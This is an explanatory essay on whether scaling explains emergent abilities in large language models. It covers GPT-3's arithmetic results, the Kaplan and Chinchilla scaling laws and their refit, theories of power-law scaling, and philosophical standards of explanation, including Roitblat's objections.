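# Emergent abilities in large language models, and whether scaling explains them

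## What was seen to emerge, and what needs explaining?

An emergent ability of a large language model is a skill, such as adding three-digit numbers, that small models lack and larger models of similar design have. The term caught on after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which test scores stayed at chance across several model sizes and then rose. Nobody had programmed these skills into the larger models, and they could not be predicted from the smaller models' scores. Some researchers conclude that size itself creates new abilities. Others suspect that the pattern comes from the tests, or complain that "emergent" is only a label for something nobody has explained.

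### Training and testing a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It does this with a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, start out random. During training, the network predicts each next token in a large amount of text. Backpropagation, the standard learning procedure, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. Programmers specify how the network learns but not what it learns, according to an explainer on emergence from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They don't enter the fact that apples grow on trees or the rule for carrying a one in addition.

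Training pushes down a quantity known as the loss. If the model gave the actual next token a probability $p$, its penalty for that token is $-\ln p$, and the loss is the average penalty over all $N$ tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01. The formula has no term for arithmetic or law. Training improves a model's arithmetic only to the extent that arithmetic, or something that helps with it, appears in the text and predicting it lowers the average loss.

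The scale of a training run has three measures: the number of parameters, the amount of text, and the compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly six operations per parameter per token. Most developers of that period also held the text fixed and enlarged the network, so parameters and compute rose together. As a result, a curve plotted against parameters looks much like one plotted against compute, and these model families provide little evidence of what more text alone would have done.

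Researchers measure what a trained model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Random guessing scores 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, but close to zero on an arithmetic test scored by exact match, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right.

Testers usually give the model the problems through few-shot prompting. They write out some solved examples, add one unsolved problem, and let the model continue the text. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. The model's parameters don't change during the test, so it can use only what it learned from ordinary text and the examples in the prompt.

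### The evidence of 2020 to 2022

Three-digit addition is the standard example of an emergent ability. Brown and colleagues showed each model 50 solved examples, tested it on 2,000 random problems, and scored its answers by exact match.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% |
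| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% |

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasted the sharp rise in three-digit addition accuracy with the smooth, predictable fall in loss over the same range of models. Accuracy was under 1% for every model below about 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The two trends are compatible, the paper argued, because three-digit sums are a tiny share of all text. Performance on them can change quickly while the average over all text barely changes, much as a single day's weather varies more than the season's mean. This explains how the two curves can coexist, but not why addition accuracy began to rise sharply at that model size.

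In the table, two-digit addition improved sharply one model size earlier than three-digit addition, so the threshold depends on the difficulty of the sums. The table includes no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold gap. The largest part of the famous jump falls within this gap, so the data cannot show whether performance rose suddenly or steadily there.

Wei and colleagues grouped such cases together under one definition, by which an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. In practice, they looked for scores that stayed near random up to some threshold of scale, then rose well above it. They showed this pattern for eight few-shot tasks across five model families: GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla.

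Their arithmetic example came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests, and mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 first scored clearly above chance at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOP, about five times as much on either measure. The ability therefore appeared at different scales in the two models, even on the same test.

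MMLU is a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects, including history, law and mathematics. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing when averaged over the subjects, while the largest models, with 70 to 280 billion, scored well above chance. For Gopher, Ganguli and colleagues report less than 30% for every model under 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to the threshold, because Chinchilla made its jump with 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's, on similar compute.

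Another example is Word in Context, in which a model must decide whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Guessing earns 50%. GPT-3 and Chinchilla, given one solved example, did not beat chance at any size. Brown and colleagues had suggested that the fault might lie in GPT-3's design, which processes text only from left to right, and proposed trying a model of similar size that works in both directions. PaLM kept the left-to-right design. With 62 billion parameters and about as much compute as GPT-3, it had not yet risen above chance, but with 540 billion parameters and some 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it did. This is the best single piece of evidence for scaling proponents, who hold that scale is the main cause of new abilities, because a larger model of the same general kind succeeded without the change in architecture that experts had proposed.

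The same survey, however, reports that PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where two larger models, LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion, did not. PaLM's training text had more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and its designers had it split numbers into separate digits. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, because retraining models that large costs too much, so PaLM's better results can't be attributed to any one of them. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale is not the only factor in whether an ability emerges, and that better methods can lower the scale at which it does.

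To see how common the pattern was, two of the authors sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand into emergent, smoothly improving, flat and unclassifiable. They acknowledged that "near-random" leaves room for judgement, and published their labels. No type of task clearly stood out as emergent. Surprisingly, arithmetic and mathematics had a fairly low share of emergent tasks. Dozens of tasks stayed flat for every model they had. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) put the total number of catalogued emergent abilities at 137.

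All these scores come from models of 2020 to 2022, and current models far exceed them. For more recent systems, Berti and colleagues cite frontier scores on tests that include competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Large models can clearly add three-digit numbers now. The old results matter because the concept of emergence was based on them and the two sides still argue over them.

### What "emergent" means

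Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, counted at least four uses of "emergent properties" in research on language models. Much of the disagreement over whether emergence is real comes from people using the term differently.

Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that is absent below a certain scale, and according to Berti and colleagues, the academic literature uses this definition most. Read literally, it is very broad. CSET points out that a professional basketball player has abilities he lacked at age five, which he gained in small steps. Wei and colleagues did not want to count such steady growth, so they relied on more than their one-sentence definition states.

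Claims of emergence relied on suddenness and unpredictability, two separate ideas that writers often conflate. Suddenness is a property of a plotted curve, so it depends on what goes on each axis and how many models the researchers tested. Unpredictability depends on the people forecasting an ability as well as on the ability itself, so a better forecasting method could make an ability stop being emergent without any change to the model. Rogers and Luccioni note the odd consequence that one could call a property emergent even if the model was explicitly trained for it, provided the developers did not know it had been.

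In the fourth and widest sense, a property is emergent if the model shows it without explicit training for it. This covers nearly everything a language model does besides predicting text, and CSET accepts that, saying that emergence is the rule in deep learning. This sense is close to an older usage in the study of complex systems, where the behaviour of an ant colony emerges from the ants. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also lists a closely related sense, which covers properties that a model learned from its pre-training data. Rogers and Luccioni remark that these could just be called "learned properties".

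Some abilities are emergent in one sense but not another. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the GPT-3 models' scores rose with each increase in size, from 7% for the smallest model to 71% for the largest. OpenAI did not train them for the quiz, but their improvement was gradual. By contrast, Wei and colleagues list as emergent a result on eight-digit addition for LaMDA, which researchers had deliberately given further training in writing out its intermediate steps. The extra training helped only above a threshold of about 40 million parameters, less than one three-hundredth of GPT-3's 13 billion.

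Some researchers want a stricter definition of emergence. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) argues that the term has been applied to quite different mechanisms behind sudden gains, and proposes to keep it for cases where several tasks improve together just as the model learns some definite structure in its data. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that a jump on a benchmark doesn't count as emergence unless the network has also reorganised internally, so that a simpler description than the full list of parameters is enough to predict what it does. By that standard, they regard emergent intelligence in language models as unproven.

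### Four questions and two objections

Someone who asks for an explanation of GPT-3's addition could be asking any of these:

1. Why does a network that learns to predict text become able to add at all?
2. Why does it become able to add three-digit numbers at around 13 billion parameters, rather than at one billion or a trillion?
3. Why does the score shoot up instead of creeping?
4. What does the trained network do, step by step, when it adds 348 and 276?

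Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. Suppose the network learns to add because the training text contains sums and predicting them lowers the loss. That is a reasonable account of why the ability exists, but it doesn't explain why small models trained on the same text with the same loss could not add.

To explain the threshold, Wei and colleagues suggested that because a network processes its input layer by layer, a problem that takes some number of sequential steps may need a network with at least a proportionate number of layers. GPT-3 had 40 layers at 13 billion parameters and 96 at 175 billion, which fits this idea. But the models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters had 32 layers each, and the larger one was still somewhat better at two-digit sums, so depth cannot be the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues presented the idea cautiously and wrote that there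 were "few compelling explanations" for why abilities emerge as they do.

The sudden jump in the curve may be partly a result of how answers are scored. Exact match gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, so it can hide gradual improvement until most answers are entirely right. Even so, the largest GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers and the smallest could not. People who say that scale explains emergence and people who say that emergence is an illusion of measurement could both be right, because they are often answering different questions.

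This early work provides the least evidence on how the network does the sum. Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was computing answers rather than looking them up, but this hint comes only from the outputs. Berti and colleagues follow Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell in treating an ability as most convincingly emergent when a compact internal mechanism explains it. They report that most of the 137 catalogued abilities have not been tested for such a mechanism.

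Herbert Roitblat, a cognitive scientist and critic of large claims for language models, raises two objections that apply to all four questions. He argues first that inferring an ability from a test score affirms the consequent, because a model with the ability would pass the test, but a model that passes may have done so some other way. His second objection is that people use "emergence" in place of an explanation of how training leads to an ability.

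## What do scaling laws explain, and what do they leave open?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss as a function of its number of parameters, the amount of text it was trained on, or the compute used to train it. These formulas are the most precise results in the debate, and scaling proponents rely on them heavily. But loss measures only how well a model predicts text on average. To explain GPT-3's ability to add, proponents must also argue that past a certain point, a network can improve its predictions only by acquiring abilities such as arithmetic.

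### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of network that GPT-3 also uses, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary). When a model had ample text and training time, its loss followed a power law in $N$, the number of parameters:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

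Under a power law, each doubling of $N$ multiplies the loss by the same factor. Here the factor is $2^{-0.076}$, or 0.95, so doubling $N$ cuts the loss by 5% and a tenfold increase cuts it by 16%. Similar laws held for the amount of text and for compute, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050. The network's shape had little effect on the loss. With nearly the same number of parameters, a network of 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

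Kaplan and colleagues warned that the constant $8.8 \times 10^{13}$ has no fundamental meaning, because it depends on how the text is split into tokens. They also expected the curve to flatten eventually, because their formula approaches zero as $N$ grows, but no model could predict every word that people write.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula, in which $D$ is the number of training tokens:

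$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since a text can usually continue in several ways. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from having only $N$ parameters, even with perfect training. $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

The formula changed how developers allocate compute. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using ten times the compute to train a model with 5.5 times the parameters on only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, and built Chinchilla to test this. Chinchilla was smaller than Gopher but was trained on more than four times as much text. It averaged 67.5% on the MMLU subject tests, over seven points higher than Gopher.

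Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published constants were wrong. They recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original charts and refitted the same formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues (unrounded) | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
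| $\alpha$ | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| $\beta$ | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The original team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. Rounding $\beta$ to 0.28 in the paper added to the error. The old constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. The individual constants are still imprecise. The standard error on $B$ is 1,293, more than half its value.

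### A tenfold increase, worked through

Two of the GPT-3 models differ by exactly a factor of ten, with 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained both on 300 billion tokens. The constants of Besiroglu and colleagues give:

$$L(1.3 \times 10^{9},\ 3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 1.82 + 0.33 + 0.13 = 2.28$$

$$L(1.3 \times 10^{10},\ 3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 1.82 + 0.15 + 0.13 = 2.10$$

The loss falls by 0.18, or 8%, which means the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the actual next token rises from 10.3% to 12.3%. The older constants give the same drop in loss, from 2.24 to 2.06. Only the term with $N$ changes, and it can't fall below zero, so with 300 billion tokens no number of parameters would bring the loss below 1.95. These numbers are only illustrative for GPT-3, because the formula comes from DeepMind's models and text. Over the same tenfold increase in parameters,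 GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit addition rose from 4.5% to 55.5%.

The calculation could not have produced those two percentages, because its formula contains only $N$, $D$ and five constants, none of which refers to arithmetic or any other ability. Ganguli and colleagues noted that sums are so rare in ordinary text that learning to add would hardly change the average loss. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one training token in a million is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that cannot add and assigns equal probability to all ten digits incurs a loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, on each of those tokens. Perfect addition would remove that loss and lower the average by 0.0000023. Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses off the chart only to within about 0.01, some four thousand times coarser. A model that can add and one that cannot could therefore sit at the same point on the curve.

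The revised formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, only 0.03 below Gopher's. Chinchilla did predict text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of texts from varied sources. On MMLU, it scored higher than Gopher in 51 subjects, the same in two and lower in four: college mathematics (32% against 37%), econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. The college mathematics test has only 100 questions, so that gap amounts to five answers and could be chance. Still, a lower average loss did not bring a visible gain in every subject. Which model has the lower loss can also depend on the type of text. Jurassic-1, a model with 178 billion parameters, was worse than Chinchilla at predicting almost every part of the Pile, but better at predicting its mathematics problems.

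*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to forecast task accuracy from a model's probabilities on individual tokens, and concluded that averaging the loss discards information that such a network can use.

### Why the loss follows a power law

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposed a geometric reason for the shape of the curve. A network turns each passage into a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space with very many dimensions. The points for real data lie on or near a curved surface, called a data manifold, which has a much smaller number of dimensions, $d$. In the same way, a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space.

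Suppose a network with $N$ parameters divides this surface into roughly $N$ patches and makes a straight-line approximation on each.

1. To cover a $d$-dimensional surface with $N$ patches, each patch needs a width $s$ proportional to $N^{-1/d}$.
2. A straight-line approximation to a smooth curve is off by an amount proportional to $s^2$.
3. The avoidable loss grows with the square of that error, so it is proportional to $s^4$, which equals $N^{-4/d}$.

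The exponent should therefore be about $4/d$. On a two-dimensional surface, four times as many parameters would halve the width of the patches and cut the avoidable loss to a sixteenth. With twelve dimensions, the same improvement would take 4,096 times as many parameters, which is why the loss on complicated data falls slowly but steadily.

Sharma and Kaplan checked the idea on small "student" networks that learned to imitate random "teacher" networks. In that setting they could vary $d$ and measure it separately from the exponent, and the two agreed. They also tested image classifiers and GPT-type models. The dimension is harder to determine for language. The exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues would mean about 53 dimensions, while the revised Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 would mean 11 or 12. Part of the difference is that only the Chinchilla formula has a floor, but nobody can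 simply read the dimension of language off a fitted curve. Without an independent measurement of $d$, the theory only restates the exponent in other terms.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the account to the amount of data. If parameters are the bottleneck, adding more of them refines the patches, and the exponent depends on the geometry of the data. They call this resolution-limited scaling. If data is the bottleneck, widening the network (putting more units in each layer) only brings the loss closer to a limit set by the data. The remaining gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the width, whatever the data looks like, which they call variance-limited scaling. Similarly, adding data gives resolution-limited scaling when data is the bottleneck and variance-limited scaling when parameters are. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional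 regression* (2024) argues against treating these as separate regimes, because in the models it analyses one resource is always the bottleneck and another is not.

The cause of scaling laws remains unsettled. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counted at least three competing explanations for resolution-limited scaling and described the causes as poorly understood. Another proposal explains the smooth curve as the combined effect of many separate skills that the network learns one by one. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) still found it unclear how such theories apply to language models, and criticized existing work for saying little about the role of the learning process. Even if the geometric account were proved, it would explain only the curve of average losses, since it treats an arithmetic problem and a line of dialogue alike, as points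 on a surface.

### The argument from prediction to ability

Scaling proponents do have a reason for expecting abilities to follow from lower loss. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern set it out at length in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in response to GPT-3 in 2020. In outline:

1. What people write depends on the world they live in and on how they think, so text carries traces of logic, cause and effect, and other people's motives.
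2. A network learning to predict text picks up the easiest patterns first, such as spelling and common phrases.
3. Once it has used those up, most of its remaining errors are in places where only a grasp of the subject would help.
4. Training keeps penalising these errors, so a large enough network with enough text will eventually acquire whatever reduces them.

Gwern gives rough figures, in bits per character, for how prediction error falls as a model learns more about language. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Knowing how often each letter and space occurs lowers this to about 5, and knowing which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. A model's sentences start to make sense at around 2, and people score about 0.7. The later improvements are tiny compared with the abilities they require. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream",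 a model that understands pronouns beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering that someone in a story died ten sentences ago lowers the figure by far less.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, made the same case in conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang in March 2023. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes him saying that the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), a transcript of that conversation, he gives the example of a detective novel. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to reveal the culprit, and the model has to predict the next word, which is the culprit's name. To do this well, it would have to follow the plot and weigh the clues.

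The example shows that understanding the plot would help a network guess the culprit's name, but not how strongly training would push it towards understanding, since the name is one word in a whole novel. The network could also improve its guess in simpler ways, such as ruling out characters who have died or favouring whoever seemed least likely.

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* argues that a model trained on human writing could know more than the writers, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Doctors who don't understand a new disease can still record what happens to each patient. To predict the next line of the case notes, a model would need to know something about the disease that the doctors don't. This is a good reply to people who say human knowledge limits what a model can know, though it leaves open whether any particular model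 would work the disease out.

Gwern offers a more specific explanation for arithmetic. A network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, so memorising takes less space at first. As the network trains on more sums, the stored list grows until the procedure would take less space, and the network may then switch to it. There are about 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100, and about a million of two numbers below 1,000. On Gwern's estimate, a network could still get by with memorising the two-digit sums but would struggle with the three-digit ones. This gives a possible reason for a threshold but not its location, and Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers where GPT-3's abilities would appear.

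Many proponents of scaling rely more on AI's track record than on any of these arguments. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton observed that over decades of work on chess, Go, speech and vision, researchers repeatedly built human expertise into their programs, and general methods that could use more computation overtook them. This history is a reason to bet on scale, but it doesn't explain how scale produces a given skill.

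When the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a co-author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, in 2023 why scaling works, he replied that "the truth is that we still don't know" and called it almost entirely an empirical fact. On the same podcast in 2026, he said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a summary of the interview, his basic model of scaling has not changed since 2017, and his list of what matters includes the quality and distribution of the data as well as compute. His forecast held up, which is evidence that scale and the other factors on his list raise ability, but it does not explain why they do.

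### Would an ability that lowers the loss be learned?

The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from "this ability would lower the loss" to "training will produce it". Hoffmann and colleagues derive their formula in a way that makes the gap easy to see. They distinguish an ideal predictor $f^*$, the best possible network with $N$ parameters $f_N$, and the network $\bar{f}_{N,D}$ that one actually gets after a single pass through $D$ tokens. The loss is then:

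$$L(\bar{f}_{N,D}) = L(f^*) + \left[L(f_N) - L(f^*)\right] + \left[L(\bar{f}_{N,D}) - L(f_N)\right]$$

These three parts correspond to $E$, $A/N^{\alpha}$ and $B/D^{\beta}$. The argument from prediction to ability holds for the ideal predictor, which must be able to add if adding improves its predictions at all. But $f_N$ might not be able to add, because its parameters are limited and the lowest loss might come from using them for place names and common idioms. Even if the best network of that size could add, training might not find it, because training moves the parameters in small steps and ends when the text runs out. The formula gives the total size of each shortfall, but not which abilities are missing as a result.

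Gwern recognized the difficulty in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, calling the argument "logically impeccable" but admitting that it felt too much like a magic trick. Learning to reason might take more text than exists. The networks might be far too small, have the wrong design, or keep absorbing facts without getting any further. Seeing GPT-3 work changed Gwern's mind. That is a good reason to believe that scaling worked, but because the observed abilities are the evidence for the theory, the theory doesn't independently explain them.

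A later essay, *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025), disputes an earlier step in the argument. It points out that training rewards a model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. After "5 + 4 =", the most likely continuation is also the correct one, so a model that predicts the text well gets the sum right. After "The solution to alignment is", where alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend, the most likely continuation is a remark that nobody has found one. A model that could somehow produce the solution would lower its score by doing so. The essay adds that many different processes could have produced the same text. Scientists choose between such possibilities by running experiments, which a network learning from a fixed collection of text can't do.

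This is a serious objection to the essay's target, the idea that prediction leads to unlimited knowledge, but a much weaker one to the claim that prediction can teach arithmetic. Correct sums outnumber incorrect ones in most text, and a million sums leave little doubt about the rule behind them. Sutskever's detective novel is an intermediate case, because a reader could arrive at the same name by several routes. The argument from prediction to ability seems strongest where the text contains many examples that follow one exact rule, and it gets weaker as the rule becomes harder to infer.

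### Three standards of explanation

Whether scale explains an ability also depends on what counts as an explanation. Philosophers of science have proposed several standards, and scaling meets some better than others.

Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to deduce it from a general law and the particular circumstances. The worked example above has this form, since it deduces a loss of about 2.10 from the formula and the model's 13 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. How well this explains the loss depends on how lawlike the formula is. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that clear scaling laws exist only for parameters, the amount of text from a fixed source, and the loss on text from that source. Even there, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula fits the original data well but predicts larger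 runs less accurately the further their compute exceeds that of the runs used to fit it.

*Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with a rival on a grid of training runs called Farseer. Both formulas accounted for more than 99% of the variation in loss when fitted to the whole grid. When they were fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid, the Chinchilla formula's errors on the most distant models were about six times as large as the rival's. The formula's practical advice has held up better than its exact equation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) upheld the rule of increasing parameters and training text together, which follows whenever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal. The formula therefore describes loss well, but only over a limited range.

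Hempel's standard has a well-known defect, which is that it can count an effect as explaining its cause. From a loss of 2.10 and 300 billion tokens, one can also use the scaling law to deduce that the model has 13 billion parameters, but the loss doesn't explain the model's size.

An ability can't be deduced from scaling laws in this way, because none of the premises is about abilities. This is the main complaint that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make about how people use scaling laws. The laws cover only the fall in perplexity, which is another way of expressing the loss ($e^L$). Users care about whether larger models gain new abilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no law covers this. Larger models have gained new abilities so far, but no established regularity gives grounds for expecting this to continue indefinitely. It might stop, for instance, if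 models can only do the kinds of task that their training text contains. Narayanan and Kapoor lean towards the view that models are limited in this way, but they call the evidence incomplete.

They are right about the formulas. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, reach a similar verdict by separating a weak hypothesis, that error falls as a power law, from a strong one, that new abilities appear as it falls. Only the weak one makes exact predictions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* compares appeals to trend lines with explaining weight by "calories in calories out", arguing that you can't tell from the losses alone that a model at 0.80 bits per character will be useful when one at 0.90 is not. There may still be a regularity that links loss to abilities, and forecasters have been looking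 for one, with mixed results. It would be a separate premise, added to the scaling laws.

James Woodward's standard suits scaling much better. On his view, one thing explains another if changing the first, while holding other causes fixed, would change the second. OpenAI came close to such an experiment with the GPT-3 models. It enlarged the network while keeping the type of text and the number of tokens the same, and the larger networks could add, so size made a difference. But the larger models also had more layers and different training settings, so not every other cause was held fixed. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape hardly matters, but this doesn't rule out an effect of the extra layers on addition, because they meant that shape changes the loss by no more than a few percent. Three percent of a loss of 2.1 is 0.06, which is far more than learning to add would lower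 the loss.

Chinchilla's success, too, may not be due entirely to how DeepMind divided its compute. DeepMind also used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and stored the parameters more precisely during training. On a test model with 680 million parameters, these changes alone produced a clear improvement. The hundreds of smaller runs behind the formula are better evidence that the number of parameters and the amount of text each affect the loss.

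Woodward's standard also covers causes other than size. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's loss on one body of text relates to its loss on other texts and on tasks. They varied the training text, model size, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), training settings and network design. The training text determined the relationship, and the other factors mattered little. The same fall in loss can therefore improve performance on a task by more or less, depending on the training text.

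Comparisons between model families also show that having more parameters isn't enough. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* repeats examples from the researcher Sara Hooker, a critic of the faith in size: Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion beats BLOOM with 176 billion. These models differ in so many ways that the examples can't identify what made the small ones better. The claim that passes Woodward's test is that, within one family of models with fixed training text, making a network ten times larger can change whether it is able to add. That explains why the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 did so much better than the 1.3-billion-parameter version, but not why the change came at that size.

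In "Thinking about Mechanisms" (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued that to explain a phenomenon is to describe the parts and activities that produce it, and how they are organised, from beginning to end. For 348 plus 276, that would mean identifying which parts of the network represent the digits, where it works out the carry, and how the result reaches the output. A scaling law describes none of this. It includes the number of parameters, $N$, but that number doesn't explain how the network adds, even if no smaller network could do it.

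Gwern's suggestion that a procedure replaces memorised sums comes closer, because it includes two kinds of component and a reason why one would replace the other. Machamer, Darden and Craver would call it a sketch of a mechanism, with the working parts still to be filled in. Nobody had found either component in GPT-3 when Gwern proposed the idea.

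## Is "emergence" an explanation or a name for what is unexplained?

Scaling laws describe how networks get better at predicting text, but they don't explain how a network becomes able to add numbers. Many writers use the word "emergence" to account for this. Roitblat's second objection, the miracle objection, is that the word sounds like an explanation but isn't one. In *Claims That Large Language Models Achieve Higher Cognitive Functions Are Bogus*, he writes that some people hold that cognitive processes emerge from the complexity of the models, but that this is "little more than a claim that 'then a miracle occurs'".

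The phrase comes from a cartoon by Sidney Harris in which two scientists look at a derivation on a blackboard. Its second step reads "Then a miracle occurs", and one scientist suggests that the other be more explicit about it. Roitblat has turned the cartoon against scaling laws too. Laid out in the same way, the reasoning he objects to goes:

1. A network learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text.
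2. Cognitive processes emerge.
3. The network can reason.

The second line gives no information about how the first leads to the third.

### "No plausible theory"

Roitblat's essay *State of thought on GenAI* goes further and claims that no even semi-plausible theory explains how a program that guesses words would acquire reasoning. He argues that if a model's output looks like reasoning, people should assume by default that the model is paraphrasing its training text. In *Language Models Not Artificial General Intelligence*, he asks what theory would justify the computer scientists Peter Norvig and Geoffrey Hinton's view that such models show the beginnings of general intelligence. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) adds that because everyone knows how engineers build and train the models, the claim that they have cognitive processes requires extraordinary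 evidence, which he thinks is missing.

This challenge is fair for general intelligence but too strong for arithmetic. Gwern's argument, that training penalises errors until the network acquires whatever reduces them, has gaps, but it describes a process rather than a miracle. Roitblat's alternative, paraphrasing, also has a gap. It explains a correct answer to 348 + 276 only if the training text contained that sum or something very close to it. Otherwise, we still need an explanation of what the network does with the digits. Knowing how engineers train the network doesn't provide one, because they don't specify what it learns.

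Roitblat also compares emergence to spontaneous generation, the old belief that living things readily arise from dead matter. He quotes Mary Shelley's introduction to the 1831 edition of *Frankenstein*, in which she recalls a story that Erasmus Darwin kept a piece of vermicelli in a glass case until it began to move. Darwin had written about vorticellae, tiny creatures that dry out and revive in water. Roitblat considers it no more likely that complexity would produce cognition than that vermicelli would come to life.

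The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the vermicelli never moved, whereas GPT-3 did produce correct sums and the dispute is over how. It is more useful as a lesson in method. In the 1660s, Francesco Redi put meat in jars, covered some of them, and found maggots only on the meat that flies could reach. Two centuries later, Louis Pasteur boiled broth in flasks with long curved necks that kept out dust, and nothing grew in it. Both experiments counted against spontaneous generation by showing that something had been getting in from outside. A language model's outside source is its training text, so the equivalent experiment would be to keep certain sums out of that text and test whether the model could still do them.

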